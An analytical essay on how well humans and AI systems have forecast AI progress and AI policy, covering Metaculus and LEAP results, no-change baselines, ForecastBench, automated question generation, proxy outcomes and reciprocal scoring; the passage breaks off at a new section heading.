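The Metaculus tournament *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) offered $50,000 in prizes and ran from December 2020 to May 2023. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 of its questions, and 69 of those had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared those answers with the forecasts that stood when each question closed.

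Overall, forecasts that were too high balanced those that were too low. AI systems did better on benchmarks than forecasters expected, while figures for computing hardware and research papers were below the forecasts. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly below the forecasts, though that could be chance.

Prieto doubts that all of these measures are informative about AI. Some of the hardware questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. The choice of hardware measure matters for compute governance because a forecaster could be too optimistic about the world's supercomputers and still underestimate how many chips are going into AI data centres.

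The forecasters were also overconfident when they were too optimistic. The true value fell below their 10th percentile more often than it fell between their 10th and 50th percentiles. If they had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread over the possible values, but the average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. The questions may have been unusually hard, or forecasters may have put little work into them. Forecasts about two years ahead were not clearly worse than forecasts for the next year. Contestants had little reason to answer carefully when a question would resolve after the prizes had gone out, usually more than two years ahead. Metaculus required them to answer these questions to qualify for a prize but didn't count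 the answers towards the ranking.

In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

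A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. The experts' forecast of 14% was still too low, but only by about three problems.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The baseline was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That already exceeded the public's median, and more than seven months remained in which an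 AI could exceed the other two.

These early results probably make the panel look more pessimistic than it was. A record score can only go up, so before the deadline we can learn that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high. The panel's accuracy will be clearer when all the questions for 2026 have resolved, including those on which little happened.

### The advantage of predicting no change

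For policy forecasts, we have to judge accuracy mostly from individual questions. CSET's test of Foretell covered 16 metrics, such as trade and spending figures, but no government decisions. The table shows a non-random sample of five questions about US policy that have a clear answer and a published crowd forecast.

| Possible change | Crowd forecast | Date of forecast | No-change forecast | Answer | Crowd's halved Brier score |
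|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or wider export controls in 2025 (RAND) | 56% | Five months before the deadline | 0% | No | 0.31 |
| Limits on exports of one Nvidia chip by November 2023 (GJ Open) | 10% | At closing | 0% | No | 0.01 |
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 (RAND) | 1% | At closing | 0% | No | 0.0001 |
| Limit on computing capacity before 2026 (Manifold) | 1.5% | Final month | 0% | No | 0.0002 |
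| New limits on Chinese developers' cloud access before 2025 (Metaculus) | 1% | Last published figure | 0% | No | 0.0001 |

The no-change forecast gets a perfect score on all five questions. The crowd's average score is 0.065, almost entirely because of the first question. If we use RAND's closing forecast of 5% instead of its July forecast, the average drops to 0.003. A fair comparison would use forecasts made the same length of time before each deadline, say six months, but operators often display only the last forecast.

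The RAND question fits a pattern that *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes. Questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve No. More than two months after the Commerce Department promised a replacement for the diffusion rule, the crowd's forecast was still 56%.

Most bills never become law, so predicting that nothing will change usually earns a good score. In an invented example, three forecasters assess 100 AI bills, four of which pass. The first gives every bill a 1% chance. The second follows the legislature closely and picks out 16 serious bills, including the four that pass. She gives each of these a 30% chance and the rest 1%. The third gives every bill 90%.

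| Forecaster | All 100 bills | The 4 that pass | The 96 that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.039 | 0.980 | 0.0001 |
| 30% for 16 serious bills, 1% for the rest | 0.030 | 0.490 | 0.011 |
| Always 90% | 0.778 | 0.010 | 0.810 |

Over all 100 bills, the second forecaster's careful work improves her score by just 0.009, and the difference is clear only in the column for the bills that passed. But a company preparing for new laws would find her forecasts far more useful, because she narrowed 100 bills down to 16 without missing any that passed.

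That column can't be the only test, though, because the third forecaster gets the best score in it by predicting that everything will pass. A safer test uses a smaller group of bills chosen before anyone knows their outcomes, such as those that have already passed one chamber. In that group, a forecaster can't get a good score simply by knowing that most bills fail.

The published record is weakest on questions where something changed. The Metaculus question on whether the EU's AI Act would regulate foundation models resolved Yes, but forecasts about several of the biggest changes since 2023 have no usable score. Metaculus annulled its question on whether the government would identify a very large training run, and the workshop forecast about reporting duties is hard to score.

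### Too slow on technology, too quick on laws?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. Their forecasts were too low in the Metaculus tournament, on LEAP's question about hard programming problems, and on Cybench and OSWorld in the 2025 survey. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also gave low probabilities to the scores that language models later reached, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

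This is much less true of other measures. The tournament's forecasts of hardware and paper counts were too high, as was the 2025 survey's forecast for SWE-Bench Verified. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, which covered questions up to 2021, found weak evidence that the crowd had expected more progress than occurred. The contrast with more recent benchmarks, which have often risen faster than people expected, could reflect a real change since 2021 or a difference in which questions people asked.

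The second half of the claim, that forecasters expect new rules too soon, has little support. Crowds gave a federal AI law and new limits on cloud access only about a 1% chance, and neither happened. The larger mistakes, in both directions, were about what presidents and their departments would do. Forecasters put too much weight on the Commerce Department's promise of new export controls. But they gave only a 15% chance to reporting requirements that Biden ordered about six months later, and their forecast of limits on foreign access to American models had fallen to 1.9% before the government imposed something similar in 2026.

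A few cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that announced plans take longer than people expect and that executive action can come with little warning. Forecasters should probably be more sceptical of officials' self-imposed deadlines and reserve a few percentage points of probability for unannounced orders.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the best models might match the average person on a forecasting site but still fell short of the top forecasters. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger mentioned two guesses about how long AI would take to catch up with the best human forecasters. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, guessed 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one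 or two, which now looks much more likely.

The most careful comparison is probably FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which Metaculus gives the same questions to bots and to professional forecasters with excellent records. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions about subjects from elections to petrol prices. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them, and used the other questions to pick the ten best bots. It then combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast.

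The score for each question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bot team gave to the correct answer and p is the probability the professionals gave to it. A negative score means the professionals did better. For each average score, the last column shows roughly what probability the bots would give to the correct answer if the professionals gave it 80%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability when professionals say 80% |
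|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 79% |

The professionals' lead in 2026 is small enough that it could be luck. They did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a wider margin. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still had higher total scores than every bot.

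The bots beat the professionals on questions with numerical answers (+3.5) but lost on yes-or-no questions (−2.5), the form most policy questions take. There were too few questions for either difference to mean much. About two thirds of the tournament's yes-or-no questions resolved No, and Metaculus gave its own bots instructions that would help with such questions. It told them to write down what would happen if nothing changed and reminded them that "the world changes slowly most of the time."

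On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The cup had hundreds of entrants, and its questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The overall ranking doesn't show how well the AIs did on that compute governance question. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as proof that AI equals the best human forecasters.

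### ForecastBench and its critics

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, uses two kinds of questions. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the others from databases of figures such as share prices, according to Epoch AI. Telling the Future reported that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable.

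That was earlier than almost anyone had forecast. In the institute's panel survey, published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The survey asked about beating the score, not matching it, but forecasters seem to have underestimated the speed of AI progress in their own field too.

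Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, had already raised several objections in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The human forecasts all date from 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty to make them comparable. Any error in that adjustment could create or hide a small lead. Many of the questions are also about weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data helps more than judgement.

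Good Judgment also relayed one superforecaster's warning that, with so many AI systems taking the test, one will eventually pass by chance. If 20 systems each independently had a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Similar systems tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower.

Early results can also be unstable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the median superforecaster on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one was by April. The superforecasters' Brier score on market questions was about 0.039 at the time, compared with 0.059 for the best AI.

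Some of these objections will have weakened by July, as more questions resolved. The objection about subject matter still applies to AI policy, because governments have rarely had to decide how to regulate a new kind of AI model, whereas share prices have long histories. An AI that matches superforecasters on a mix of both kinds of question could be better than them at forecasting share prices and worse at forecasting government decisions.

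AI systems are also weaker at conditional forecasts, which policymakers often want so they can see what will happen if they adopt a rule. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, though that test is about a year old, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts who spoke to the blog thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, though it already equals or beats them on ordinary ones.

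### Questions written by machines

AI can also write the questions. The forecasting company FutureSearch tested this in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. An AI agent read a news article or a company forecast, searched the web and proposed up to seven questions. Another agent wrote the resolution criteria. Other agents then checked whether each question was worth asking, had only one reasonable interpretation and could be settled. The system kept 1,499 of 14,073 drafts. The largest group, with 337 questions, was about regulatory and policy actions.

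The questions covered the last months of 2025, and AI agents resolved them in January 2026. Three copies of an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched each answer, and an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 settled disagreements between them. A human expert then checked 100 answers and found that three of the questions should have been annulled and that the system had resolved four incorrectly, including two of those three. After allowing for the small sample, FutureSearch estimates that 3.9% of its questions need annulling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that 4.9% of its resolutions are wrong (1.6% to 9.8%).

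Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, and it annulled 30 of 327 in the spring 2026 tournament. The automated questions therefore seem about as sound as those on a good forecasting site. However, outside forecasters rejected 8% of a sample as ambiguous or flawed and called another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

FutureSearch also used the questions to test AI forecasters. Gemini 3 Pro had the best halved Brier score, 0.134, followed by GPT-5 with 0.149. About 29% of the questions resolved Yes, so always forecasting 29% would have scored 0.207, and always forecasting 0% would have scored 0.292. The AI systems clearly did better than the base rate, but their average forecasts were too high, at between 37% and 42%. This is some evidence that AI systems, at least, overestimate the chance of change, although the questions cover all subjects and not just laws.

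Gemini 3 Pro may have had a small advantage because it was also the main resolver. A model that misreads a question when forecasting might misread it the same way when deciding the answer, and get credit for the mistake. The human check found only two wrong yes-or-no answers in 100, so this probably didn't change the ranking, but it would be better to use different models for forecasting and resolving.

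### What cheap questions would change

Questions that take little effort to ask and answer could fix several problems with the policy record. An operator could ask about every AI bill in every American state, and enough of those bills should become law to judge forecasters on cases where something changed. It could ask AI systems for a new forecast of each bill at exactly twelve, six and three months before the deadline. It could also ask about the same event in several ways, since AI systems, unlike human forecasters, wouldn't tire of so many questions.

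There is already some demand for such forecasts. Mantic, a British startup, gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

FutureSearch's agents had trouble with databases that need a search form, with long PDF documents, and with proving that something obscure had not happened. For example, they took a lack of news stories as evidence that the US Treasury had not added at least five names linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list, when it had. AI policy has many questions of this kind, such as whether an agency has quietly issued guidance or refused an export licence.

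Bills in different states are also often copies of each other, so 50 questions about them may provide much less evidence than they appear to. Even if a machine can write 1,000 clear questions about AI law, we still need another way to judge which of those laws matter in the long run.

When an event is rare, even a low error rate in recording outcomes can badly distort forecasters' scores. Suppose 40 of 1,000 bills pass, and the resolver records all 40 correctly but also records 1% of the failed bills as passed. That adds about 10 false passes, so one in five recorded passes is wrong. A good forecaster who gave those bills a 1% chance would score very badly on each. FutureSearch's expert needed an average of 13 minutes to check an answer, so checking all 1,000 bills would take more than 200 hours. Checking only the 50 recorded passes would take about 11 hours and catch every false one, but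 it wouldn't find any laws the resolver had missed.

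## What can success on proxies show about long-run outcomes?

Suppose a forecaster has an excellent record on chip rules and incident counts, and she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 2%. What her record tells us about the long run depends on three claims:

- she is good at forecasting proxies
- her skill carries over to questions about the distant future
- the proxies are connected to the outcome we care about

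To trust her 2%, we have to believe that she is skilled and that her skill carries over to long-run questions. Alternatively, we could ignore her views on 2100 and treat her forecasts of next year's laws as evidence about the risk. Whether her skill carries over then matters much less, but the laws have to be connected to the risk.

The easiest claim to check is that forecasters can predict proxies with skill. Checking it takes a few hundred resolved questions and a comparison with simple rules, such as always predicting no change. The record so far supports the claim fairly well for AI technology, but there is little evidence for AI policy.

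To test whether short-range forecasting skill carries over to long-range forecasts, we would need people who made forecasts decades ago and also have short-range scores. Such data are very scarce. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who concluded that we don't know whether the skill carries over. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still calls this an open problem. Metaculus has started to collect suitable forecasts by asking people for the same statistics in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122, but most of the answers won't be known for a long time.

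Economic forecasts have longer records, and these suggest that whether short-run accuracy carries over to longer horizons depends on the subject. Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research has beaten simple statistical models on inflation at nearly all horizons, but on GDP growth the models do better beyond about five years.

The hardest claim to establish is that a proxy is connected to the outcome. The best evidence would be many cases in which somebody changed the proxy and researchers then observed the outcome, which is impossible when the outcome is human extinction.

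### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best data in this field on whether success on proxies carries over to long-run outcomes come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Eighty of them were specialists, including 32 in AI, and the rest were superforecasters.

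Superforecasters and specialists first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists for another round of debate, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think so little change would be puzzling if people had weighed the evidence impartially. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their own views, especially when they ran less risk of being embarrassed by being proved wrong. In support, they point out that the people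 most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Some participants have offered a simpler explanation: they were tired, having already taken part for months by the time the two groups met.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including several about AI. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the outcomes on four AI benchmarks, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

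| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we multiply each column's four probabilities together, the specialists' forecasts made this set of outcomes about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. That calculation treats the four results as independent, but rapid improvement in language models was behind all of them. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3. On these four results alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally on the speed of AI progress should now favour the specialists with 74% to 98% confidence.

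This is a much weaker reason to accept the specialists' views on danger, because a person can be right that AI will improve quickly and still be wrong about whether people will lose control of it.

The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which may explain why they did better on AI and worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

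Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so the rules were hard to beat. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

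### What a near-zero correlation rules out

The institute also found that the more accurate participants didn't hold different views about the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. If most participants answered most of the questions, the result makes a strong relationship between *measured* accuracy and views on risk unlikely. But a score on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise hides relationships:

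observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from lasting skill rather than luck. If it were 25%, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.15 and could easily have gone undetected in the tournament. Reliability may well be that low, because it can take hundreds of questions to tell apart two forecasters of slightly different skill, and these participants were all fairly skilled.

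Even a perfectly measured correlation of zero between forecasters' accuracy on proxies and their estimates of a long-run risk wouldn't show that skill fails to carry over. The correlation only measures whether more accurate forecasters tend to give higher or lower estimates. Suppose the most reasonable estimate of the risk is 3%. The accurate forecasters might all say 3%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 0.3% and the other half 30%. On a logarithmic scale, which suits small probabilities, both groups have the same average, so the correlation would be zero. The accurate forecasters would still be much better guides to the long run.

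Even a strong correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and estimates of long-run risk wouldn't have shown which long-run estimates were right. Someone who habitually expects little to change will do well on most two-year questions, and will probably also give a low probability of catastrophe by 2100. If accurate forecasters had been the least worried, that habit might have explained both their accuracy and their low estimates, without showing that it produces accurate forecasts over 78 years.

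The tournament therefore provides little evidence about whether success on proxies carries over to long-run outcomes. It does count against two popular arguments: that we should dismiss AI risk because the best forecasters do, and that we should take it seriously because the people who worry about it have better forecasting records.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. It covers computing research budgets, employment in rich countries, the software industry's share of the American economy, nuclear weapons use, deadly epidemics and more climate technology. The answers will show whether people who forecast well over two years also do so over eight, and whether those who forecast well over eight years have different views about 2100.

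One of the AI questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of an influential book on the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence. The question could therefore seriously damage the superforecasters' reputation on AI but can hardly improve it.

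### How a plausible proxy can mislead

A forecaster whose skill carries over perfectly could still be forecasting the wrong things. One reason is that a proxy and an outcome can have a common cause. For example, as AI companies grow, they hire more safety researchers and also train more powerful models. The number of safety researchers would then rise along with the danger even if their work had no effect on it.

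A government may also adopt a policy because the danger has risen, as with the paired questions on limiting compute. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate during Covid. A forecaster who is certain that masks save lives might still expect more deaths in a year with a mandate than in one without.

A measure can also become less reliable once people have a reason to change it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose a country's safety rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The number of models above that line might at first be a reasonable guide to how many powerful systems exist. But a developer who wants to avoid the rules can stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spend the money saved on more computing power for the model when people use it. The count would then fall even though the systems were no less powerful.

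Medical researchers have decades of experience with misleading proxies. It can take years to learn whether a treatment prevents deaths, so they often use a surrogate endpoint, a marker they can measure sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. A treatment can improve the marker and still harm the patient.

The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many prescribed the drugs expecting them to save lives. The trial's investigators first confirmed that the drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. The results, published in 1991, showed that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared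 with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

A forecast that the drugs would suppress extra heartbeats would have scored very well. The extra beats were a real sign of danger, probably because damaged heart muscle causes both extra beats and sudden death. But suppressing the beats didn't repair the muscle, and the drugs could themselves cause fatal rhythms.

There is a mathematical reason why two encouraging links can add up to a harmful treatment. If a treatment has a correlation of r₁ with a marker, and the marker has a correlation of r₂ with survival, then the treatment's correlation with survival can lie anywhere in this range:

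r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If a treatment has a correlation of 0.8 with a proxy, and the proxy has a correlation of 0.3 with survival, the correlation between treatment and survival could be anywhere from −0.33 to +0.81. We can only be sure it is positive if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 0.73. Similarly, if a law reliably increased the number of incident reports, and countries with more reports tended to be somewhat safer, we couldn't conclude that the law makes anyone safer.

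Medical researchers can test a marker by pooling many trials and checking whether the treatments that improved it most also helped patients most. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes. It might be possible for smaller harms, for instance by comparing collisions per mile in places that require reports on self-driving cars with those in places that don't. That would be worth doing, although findings about car accidents would be weak evidence about extinction. The scores that McCaslin and colleagues gave to questions from their conditional trees can't replace such tests, because they measure how strongly people believe in a connection, not whether it exists.

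### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Some questions about long-run risk or the effects of policy can never be settled, so a normal scoring rule can't reward people for answering them carefully. Reciprocal scoring can be used instead. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median.

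People rewarded for giving the same forecast may agree on one that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could settle on any of the three, because once everyone has chosen the same answer, nobody gains by changing theirs. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they have to do it too to match her. This assumes that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer.

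The paper also gives a more general model, in which a forecaster chooses her forecast f to get the best payoff:

payoff = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − cost of effort

Here θ is the truth, m is the average of the other forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize for agreeing. Her best forecast is an average of her estimates of θ and m, weighted by α and π. If she believes everybody's information is unbiased, her best guess about what others will say is the same as her best guess about the truth, so she reports that guess.

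However, the prize does not correct a mistake that all the forecasters share. For example, if they all rely on one flawed study and overestimate deaths by 50,000, they will still agree with each other and collect the prize money.

Forecasters may also ignore information that they think the other team lacks. The proposed remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they know. If each member of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). A team of 12, the size used in the Covid study, will miss it 28% of the time.

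### The randomised test

Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions that would soon have answers. In June 2021 they asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of earthquakes. They randomly assigned the 1,284 people in the final sample to three groups. In the first, the five most accurate forecasters would each win $100. In the second, the same prize would go to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, they drew the winners at random.

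The table shows each group's median error, on a scale where lower is better and the control group's mean is zero. A separate group of 17 superforecasters also took part.

| Reward for | Error in best guesses | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Real accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Real accuracy (superforecasters) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

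On best guesses, people rewarded for matching the panel did about as well as those rewarded for accuracy, and clearly better than the control group. When forecasters also had to say how uncertain they were, rewarding matches with the panel worked slightly less well than rewarding accuracy (p = 0.03). The test can't show that the two methods are equally good, because the difference in best guesses is uncertain by about 0.14 either way, and the gain over the control group was only 0.18.

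A bigger limitation is that the superforecasters in the study competed for prizes based on their actual accuracy. If they were also the panel, which seems likely, the people trying to match them were predicting the forecasts of people who were trying to be accurate. On a question about 2100, both teams would only be trying to match each other's forecasts. The experiment didn't test that situation, which is the one the method is meant for.

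### Ranking Covid policies

In the second study, the teams did try to predict each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated American Covid deaths in 2020 and 2021, first with no sudden change in policy and then under 11 separate policies and two policy packages. To avoid the problem with mask mandates, they had to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately and that everything else stayed the same. The difference between the forecasts with and without a policy is then an estimate of its effect on deaths.

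The teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the most from a package of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent more than 40,000 deaths that year. They expected the least from a $20 billion vaccine prize, presumably because a vaccine would come too late to help much in 2020.

Later research supports parts of the forecasters' ranking, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gives less support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the best single policy. But they were judging a stricter order than most American states imposed, so they weren't clearly wrong.

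The forecasts of total deaths can be checked directly, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. The ranking could still be right, because it depends on the differences between forecasts. But an official who took the teams' agreement as a sign that they understood the pandemic would have been badly misled. Both teams had access to the same published models and news reports, which could explain much of the agreement.

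The forecasters mostly seem to have answered honestly. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reported forecasts differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

### Agreement and truth

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using the method for extinction and other extreme risks. For each long-range question, forecasters would predict both the event and the other team's forecast of it. The first prediction might take until 2050 to score, but the second could be scored the next day, so forecasters would get some feedback while they still remembered their reasoning. Teams could also predict each other's judgements of which questions are worth asking and which policies would reduce the risk.

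They accept that predicting opinions is less solid than predicting events. They reply that scores for predicting opinions should be treated as imperfect proxies for real accuracy, and trusted only if they reduce random variation in people's estimates, reduce systematic bias, or help predict events that can be checked. They also think that much of the benefit would come from people who update their views quickly on events one to five years away, which makes it less important whether accuracy carries over to the distant future.

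This reply is reasonable, but it turns the reciprocal score into another proxy that needs evidence connecting it to long-run outcomes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a small test. In the first results, published in 2023, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some people took this as a reason to favour the lower estimates. Two years later, the participants with the best scores on real events showed no tendency to give lower estimates.

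The later result covers only 38 questions, so it can't prove that the earlier one was meaningless. But the earlier result has a simple alternative explanation. People often assume that others think as they do, so those with typical views will predict the median well without knowing anything special about the future. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, which would have lowered their reciprocal scores whether or not they were right about AI.

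### The LEAP question about rapid progress

It is easy to mistake a forecast of opinions for a forecast of events. On one LEAP question, the average expert expected that 23% of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario for AI progress over a slow and a moderate one. The institute first misreported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A critic showed how far apart the two can be, using an invented panellist who really does believe that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. This panellist thinks that if progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that the panel's most common answer will be "rapid". If progress isn't rapid, she thinks there is still a 20% chance of that answer. Her probability that "rapid" will be the most common choice is then:

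0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

This can happen even if the panel is unbiased. If it has a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, the result is 28%.

But LEAP asked about the share of panellists, which is different again. Suppose she expects 86% of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average:

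0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

If LEAP scored by absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. So her belief that rapid progress has a 23% chance can lead her to answer 20%, 23%, 28%, 35% or 36%, depending on the question, the scoring and her opinion of the panel.

Few people would do these calculations in the middle of a long survey. The description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question. Some of the answers behind the 23% are therefore probably direct estimates of the chance of rapid progress and others are predictions of a vote, and nobody can now separate the two.

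The institute corrected its wording but defended asking the question this way. A vote can be counted and the forecasts scored, even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, added that a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say.

Those are good reasons to include a question about the vote, but not to rely on it alone. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who is sure progress will be slow and expects half the panel to get it wrong. The critic suggested asking panellists for their own probability of each scenario, the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would agree with them if progress really were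 rapid. The first answer can't be scored, but most readers thought that was what they were getting.

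## Do the forecasts change decisions, and can they be manipulated?

There is little public evidence that forecasts have changed decisions about AI policy, and most of it comes from the organisations that produced the forecasts. The most detailed account of an attempt to use forecasts this way describes CSET's trial of Foretell in a debate among specialists.

### The Pentagon and Silicon Valley

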